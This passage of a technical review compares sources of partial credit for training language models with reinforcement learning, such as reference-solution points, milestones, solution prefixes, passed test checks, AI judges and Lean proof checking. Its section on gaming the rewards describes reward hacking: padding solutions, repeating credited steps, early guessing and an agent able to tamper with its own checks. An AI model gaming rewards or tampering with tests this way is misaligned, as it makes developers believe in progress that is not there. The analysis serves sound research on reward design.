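The experiments on mathematics problems don't quite meet these conditions. The Gemini model that built the graphs was told "Do not let a final answer obsolete specific derivations". But if one applies the rules in the instructions' ten-point example in a chain, a correct final answer covers every point except the first, so a correct answer with no working scores nine out of ten. An attempt that reaches the first nine points but never gives the answer also scores nine. Full marks still require the right answer, but a correct solution can tie with a failed one, which the proof rules out.

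The assumption that some policy always succeeds is also doubtful when attempts must be short. In one experiment, the model had only 4,096 tokens per attempt and had never solved a training problem within that limit. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that when the limit makes success impossible, the best behaviour is to collect as much partial credit as possible, so the guarantee has little bearing on the run where partial credit mattered most.

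### Results on nearly unsolvable problems

For that experiment, Fu and colleagues chose 382 mathematics problems that a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model failed in all 16 attempts but solved at least once when given the first ten paragraphs of a solution. They left out another 219 problems that it failed even with this help. They trained the model with the 4,096-token limit, then tested it with up to 16,384 tokens, apparently on the same problems.

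| Training | Solved in one attempt | Solved within eight attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4% | 2.3% |
| Outcome rewards | 0.4% | 2.3% |
| Judge of step correctness | 0.9% | 5.4% |
| POPE, adapted | 1.2% | 6.3% |
| Point matching without shortcutting | 2.1% | 9.3% |
| Point matching | 3.5% | 14.8% |

After training with point matching, the model solved about 57 of the 382 problems within eight attempts, compared with about 9 before training. Training with outcome rewards changed nothing, because only about 0.2% of attempts belonged to groups that the model could learn from, compared with about 95% with point matching. This is good evidence that partial credit can help a model start learning where outcome rewards can't, although most of the problems remained unsolved.

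Some of the improvement may be specific to the training problems, since the reward leads the model towards one solution to each. In a separate experiment on somewhat easier problems, point matching raised single-attempt accuracy from 15.6% to 25.8% on the training problems and from 41.6% to 45.9% on test problems. Outcome rewards reached 20.3% and 44.1%, so point matching's advantage was much smaller on the test problems.

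The result for the step-correctness judge fits the earlier observation that a step can be correct without making progress, because that judge rewarded valid reasoning either way. But it also received each segment without the text before it, which may have made its scores less accurate.

Partial credit sometimes worked only when combined with outcome rewards. On synthetic word problems that needed 24 operations, Fu and colleagues raised an untrained model's accuracy from about 6% to 19% by combining point matching with outcome rewards. Point matching alone reached only 6.3%. They found that outcome rewards taught the model to format its answers and finish within the token limit.

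Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the reference solutions, which supplied the information about how to solve the problems. Other Gemini models extracted the points and judged the attempts, but those tasks may not need a stronger model. On the synthetic problems, Qwen3-4B-Instruct recovered at least 97% of the true points from a given solution, about as many as the Gemini models.

### Five milestones on a single problem

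Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, tested graded rewards on one competition problem. It asks how many pairs of whole numbers from −100 to 100 satisfy

$$12x^2 - xy - 6y^2 = 0$$

The left side factors into $(3x+2y)(4x-3y)$. The first factor is zero for 67 pairs and the second for 51, which makes 118. Both counts include the pair (0, 0), so the right answer is 117.

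A 32-billion-parameter judge checked each attempt for five milestones, worth 0.60 in total: a correct algebraic approach (0.05), the right relations between $x$ and $y$ (0.05), correct use of the limits (0.10), a correct count for at least one case (0.15), and the subtraction of the double-counted pair (0.25). The right answer earned 1, and the near miss of 118 earned 0.60.

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved the problem in 3.9% of 128 attempts before training. Training raised its success rate to 10.2% with outcome rewards and 92.2% with the graded reward. The difference between the two rewards is large, but the model's success rate was not close to zero before training.

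Clay and colleagues also trained a version of the model to avoid the correct behaviour, so that it did start from zero. With the graded reward, its average reward rose to about 0.6, but it still never gave the right answer. It would average 0.6 by reaching every milestone without the answer, or by answering 118 every time. If every attempt earns 0.6, the zero-success problem has only moved to the last step. This case is artificial, because ordinary models haven't been trained against the right answer.

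The same happened in their experiments on reproducing a film quotation, where the graded reward was higher when fewer character edits separated the model's text from the target. Qwen3-1.7B produced the exact quotation in 0.5% of samples before training, 10% after outcome rewards and 48.8% after graded rewards. Qwen3-8B never produced it in 10,000 samples before training, and still never did after either kind of training. Across the two tasks, all six models that started at 0% ended at 0%. Clay and colleagues conclude that a dense, accurate reward can teach behaviour with "vanishing support" in the original model. Their results support this only for behaviour that they observed, if rarely, before training.

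All the partial credit came from people who knew the solution. They chose the milestones, set the credit for each and anticipated the most likely wrong answer. That was practical for one problem with a known answer, but would be much harder for a problem that nobody has solved.

### Starting from part of the solution

POPE, the method of Qu and colleagues, gives the model the beginning of a reference solution, which may be human-written, and asks the model to continue. The model would rarely write this beginning itself. The reward depends only on the final answer, not on scores for individual steps.

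Qu and colleagues choose how much of the reference solution to reveal by trying prefixes of several lengths and taking the shortest from which the model succeeds at least once. If none works, they use a random prefix from the first quarter of the solution. Half of the training prompts include the prefix, and the rest contain only the original problem. The model trains only on its own continuations, never on the reference text.

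The aim is for the model to solve the problem without help. Once it can finish from an intermediate state, it only has to reach a similar state by itself. Qu and colleagues think backtracking makes this easier, because a model that revisits the given steps also practises from states closer to the start. To test this, they told the model not to repeat or paraphrase the prefix. As they had predicted, it then solved more problems with the prefix and fewer without it.

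On problems that the model had failed in all 128 attempts, POPE raised single-attempt accuracy without a prefix from 0.6% to 15.5%. Training with ordinary outcome rewards reached 13.6%, so most of the gain did not depend on the prefixes. Even at 0.6%, about one group of eight attempts in 22 would contain a success if all the problems were equally hard, and a few early successes can be enough to start learning. The prefixes made more difference over 16 attempts, where POPE solved 42.5% of the problems and outcome rewards 32.9%. When the training set also included a thousand easier problems, single-attempt accuracy on the hard problems was 14.0% with the prefixes and 2.2% without them.

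Fu and colleagues may underrate POPE in their comparison. They always revealed one paragraph, whereas the original method searches for a length that works. They also told the model not to copy or rephrase the given text, which resembles the instruction that had weakened the transfer.

In POPE, the information comes from the reference solution and the answer key. The model must also be able to use the solution prefix it is given. Qu and colleagues say that some problems require knowledge the model lacks altogether, so a prefix may not be enough. They suggest the model may then have to learn directly from the reference text.

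### Counting the checks that pass

Programming tasks often come with tests, which can give graded credit without any comparison to a reference solution. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *T1*, trained a 122-billion-parameter model to carry out tasks in a Linux terminal, such as finding and repairing a defect in a program. Each task has a set of automatic checks, called assertions. If $P$ of them pass at the end of an attempt, the reward is

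$$r = \frac{P}{20}$$

This reward arrives only at the end of an attempt, unlike a step label, and a separate value model estimates how much each part of the attempt contributed. The reward is the number of checks passed divided by 20 for every task, so passing 10 of 20 checks earns 0.5 and passing 2 of 4 earns 0.1. Yang and colleagues chose this over the fraction passed because they had designed harder tasks to have more checks, each representing roughly the same amount of work.

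The model resolved 49.4% of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1 before reinforcement learning and 64.0% after it. An earlier run with pass-or-fail rewards reached 47.2%, but it also used different tasks, a weaker starting model and a less well-prepared value model. Yang and colleagues say they have no matched comparison. The graded reward was not sufficient by itself. With the same tasks and reward, GRPO scored 51.7% after both 10 and 20 steps, while the method they adopted scored 56.2% after 10.

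Passed checks may not track progress. During training, the average reward rose from 0.25 to about 0.345 in the first 50 steps, or nearly two more passed checks per attempt. It then stayed almost flat for 60 steps, while the benchmark score climbed from about 56% to its peak of 64%. The benchmark gain equals about seven tasks, and part of it may come from picking the best checkpoint.

Yang and colleagues suggest that the model began to pass different checks rather than more checks. This can change the number of resolved tasks because a task counts as resolved only when all its checks pass. Suppose two tasks have four checks each. Passing three on both gives six passed checks and no resolved tasks. Passing four on one and two on the other also gives six, but resolves one task. The reward is the same in both cases because it has no bonus for completion.

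Checks can also differ greatly in how much progress they require. An empty file would pass a check that the file exists, although the work has hardly begun. To reduce such problems, Yang and colleagues used another language model to reject tasks with weak checks, hidden requirements or shortcuts.

The results don't show how much the reward helped on tasks that the model had never solved. Reinforcement learning raised the score on the benchmark's hard tasks only from 30% to 33%, but on medium tasks from 58% to 78%. Training also discarded many of the slowest attempts, which tend to come from harder tasks. In one step, the system cancelled 48 of 561 attempts to save time, losing any partial credit in them.

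The information in this reward comes from whoever writes the checks. Language models generated these tasks, and each task had a reference solution that passed its checks, so all of them were solvable. But in principle a person can write tests for a program that nobody has written yet, so written checks, unlike reference solutions, can be used on problems with no known solution.

### Judges without an answer key

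In the Qwen comparison, labels from an AI judge did better than rollout labels on hard problems. In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) tried to improve judge labels by using more compute for judging, without an answer key.

Their verifier, a 32-billion-parameter model, judged every solution 16 times, and they labelled each step with the majority verdict. They then trained a 14-billion-parameter PRM on about 63,000 labelled solutions. Its F1 on *ProcessBench* was 67.5, compared with 63.9 when the verifier judged each solution once.

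Giving the verifier the right answer lowered its score slightly, to 66.4. Rahman and colleagues explain that the answer biased the verifier, which tended to approve flawed steps in solutions that reached the right answer and reject sound steps in solutions that didn't. Rejecting sound steps would especially harm partial credit on a never-solved task, where every solution ends in a wrong answer.

Their PRM also worked well as a reward. Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 47.4% on six benchmarks after training with it, compared with 43.9% after training with answer checks. However, this reward was a single yes or no for the whole solution. On a task the model never solves, an accurate judge would mark every attempt wrong and so be no more useful than an answer key.

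Another of their reward formulas does give partial credit. If the PRM accepts $k$ of $n$ steps and its overall verdict $y$ is 0 or 1, a properly formatted solution earns

$$0.4\,\frac{k}{n} + 0.6\,y$$

An accurate judge would accept three of the four steps in the failed divisibility attempt, which would earn 0.3.

### When judging is easier than solving

Checking a step is often easier than finding it. In the competition problem above, finding the factors takes some searching, but multiplying them out takes one line, so a model that rarely finds such a factorisation could still recognise a correct one. A reference solution makes the judge's task easier still, since the judge mainly has to compare two pieces of text.

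The advantage disappears when the mistake is an omission. To reject the answer 118, a judge has to detect that the count includes (0, 0) twice, which is also what the solver needed to detect.

The same difficulty arises if a model judges its own work. Suppose the weak model from the divisibility problem treats subtracting the overlap a third time as correct. It can confirm the first three counts by division, but it will probably also approve the final step. Its labels would be 1, 1, 1, 1, whereas its rollouts gave 0, 0, 0, 0. Neither set shows where the mistake is. The judge's labels may do more harm in training, because they give full credit to the wrong answer, while the zeros cause no update.

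Repeated judging removes mistakes that a judge makes only occasionally. Rahman and colleagues labelled 788 steps themselves. Their labels matched a single verdict on 76% of the steps and the majority verdict on 89%. If all 16 verdicts were independent and each had a 76% chance of being right on every step, the majority would be right about 99% of the time. The much smaller improvement suggests that the verifier repeats the same mistakes on some steps, and more votes won't correct those.

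A judge doesn't always have to be stronger than the model it judges. When Rahman and colleagues replaced their verifier with one the same size as the model that wrote the solutions, majority voting still raised the F1 from 61.8 to 65.1. This suggests that models can judge many steps they don't reliably write. But the training problems had mixed difficulty, so the average doesn't show how well a verifier judges problems it can't solve. Researchers could test this by comparing its verdicts with human labels on only the problems it never solves.

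### Steps checked by a proof assistant

A formal proof checker doesn't share a language model's misconceptions. *LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) used Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs written in its own formal language. For each theorem, a language model wrote a proof in ordinary English and paired every step with a formal version. The model got no feedback from Lean, so its mistakes remained in the proof.

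Lean then checked the formal steps in order. Every step before the first failure counted as correct, and the failed step and all later ones as incorrect. In one example, the fifth of six steps contains the unjustified claim that conjugating $x$ by $y$ leaves $x$ unchanged. The first four steps get positive labels even though the proof fails.

This method requires a formal statement of the theorem and a model that can express its steps in Lean. It doesn't need an answer key or a successful proof, so it can give partial credit on a theorem that the model has never proved. However, Lean checks only that a step is valid, not that it leads towards a proof.

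The main weakness is the translation, because a step can be sound in English and still fail in Lean if its formal version is faulty. A second model reviewed each failure, tried once to repair syntax errors, and classified the remaining failures. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues removed the proofs whose first failure came from the formalisation, which left 10,634 proofs with about 152,000 labelled steps.

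In an audit, Claude Opus 5 judged proofs without seeing their labels. Before the removal, it disputed only one of 52 proofs labelled correct, but found no mistake in 20 of 47 labelled incorrect. Even in the two largest classes of supposedly mathematical errors, which stayed in the data, it judged 13 of 30 rejected steps to be sound. The audit is imperfect because the auditor is a language model, but it suggests that Lean's positive labels are reliable and that its negative labels often mark correct work as wrong, as rollout labels do on hard problems.

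The labels were still useful for training. A 4-billion-parameter verifier trained on them labelled every step correctly in 74.7% of held-out proofs from the same source, compared with 60.3% after equal training on PRM800K. It was better on three of four outside benchmarks, including one of graded olympiad proofs, where it scored 66.4% against 57.0%. On *ProcessBench*, which consists of ordinary solutions instead of formalised theorems, training on PRM800K worked better, with an F1 of 83.0 against 74.9. These experiments tested whether the verifier could recognise and select good proofs, but did not use it to train a model on theorems the model had never proved.

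### Gaming the rewards

Models can learn to earn partial credit without making progress. A PRM trained on PRM800K eventually rewarded empty answers and expressions of thanks. The newer sources of partial credit have similar weaknesses.

Clay and colleagues expected their model to repeat early steps that were known to earn credit, so they subtracted 0.3 for repeating steps without reaching the answer. They also gave more credit for later milestones. If every milestone earned equal credit, a model might stop after the first three, since continuing would risk a mistake for little gain.

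In preliminary experiments with a 27-billion-parameter model, Yang and colleagues found that rewarding passed checks led to longer and longer attempts. With their larger model, the number of actions roughly doubled and then levelled off. The agent could also cheat more directly by tampering with the checks, because they run inside an environment it controls. Yang and colleagues had no safeguard to detect tampering while the agent worked.

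The instructions for point matching tell the judge to accept a result that appears in the attempt even if the reasoning behind it is unsound, so a model could earn credit for a lucky guess. Fu and colleagues found that when they allowed 8,192 tokens during training, the model tended to guess the answer early and stop reasoning. They attribute this to the length limit. Shortcutting may also encourage guessing, since a correct guess earns credit for most of the points the model skipped.

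Rahman and colleagues also had to take countermeasures because they found that models exploited the rewards in ways specific to PRMs that write out their judgements. A model could also exploit the formula that rewards the share of accepted steps by padding its solution. Adding six trivial but correct steps to the divisibility attempt would raise the share from three quarters to nine tenths and the reward from 0.30 to 0.36, without bringing the attempt any closer to the answer.

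### Sources of step credit compared

The table compares the main sources of partial credit, from human labels to proof checkers. Some score individual steps, while POPE and written checks score only the end of an attempt.

| Source of credit | What it requires | Above zero on a never-solved task? | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, PRM800K | Labellers who can judge each step | Yes | Misses subtle mistakes; credits correct steps that lead nowhere |
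| The model's own rollouts, *VinePPO* | Answer key and many samples | Only if a rollout happens to succeed | Gives correct steps a zero |
| Rollouts from another model, Math-Shepherd and PAVs | Answer key and a model that sometimes succeeds | Yes, if the other model succeeds | Credits wrong steps that a strong completer can repair |
| Binary search, OmegaPRM | Answer key and at least one success | No, the filter removes the question | Places the first mistake too early |
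| Step rewards derived from outcomes, Yuan and colleagues | Complete solutions marked right or wrong | Only by generalising from other tasks | Repeats the verdict on the whole solution |
| Probability of the right answer, Royer and colleagues | Answer key and access to the model's probabilities | Yes | Can rise during a wrong solution |
| A PRM trained on other problems | Step labels for those problems | Yes | Generalises badly; rewards text that merely looks right |
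| Points on a reference solution, Fu and colleagues | A worked solution and a judge | Yes | Undervalues other routes; credits guesses |
| Milestones for one problem, Clay and colleagues | A known solution, chosen milestones and a judge | Yes | Stops distinguishing attempts once all reach the same milestone |
| Part of a reference solution, POPE | A worked solution and an answer key | Yes, if the model can finish from the prefix | Gives no credit to steps in the model's own failed attempts |
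| Written checks, Yang and colleagues | Tests that can pass separately | Yes | Counts easy checks as progress |
| Repeated AI judgement, Rahman and colleagues | A model that can judge the steps | Yes, if the reward uses the step verdicts | Repeats the judge's own misconceptions |
| Proof checker, Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues | A formal statement and a formal version of each step | Yes | Rejects sound steps when their formal version fails |
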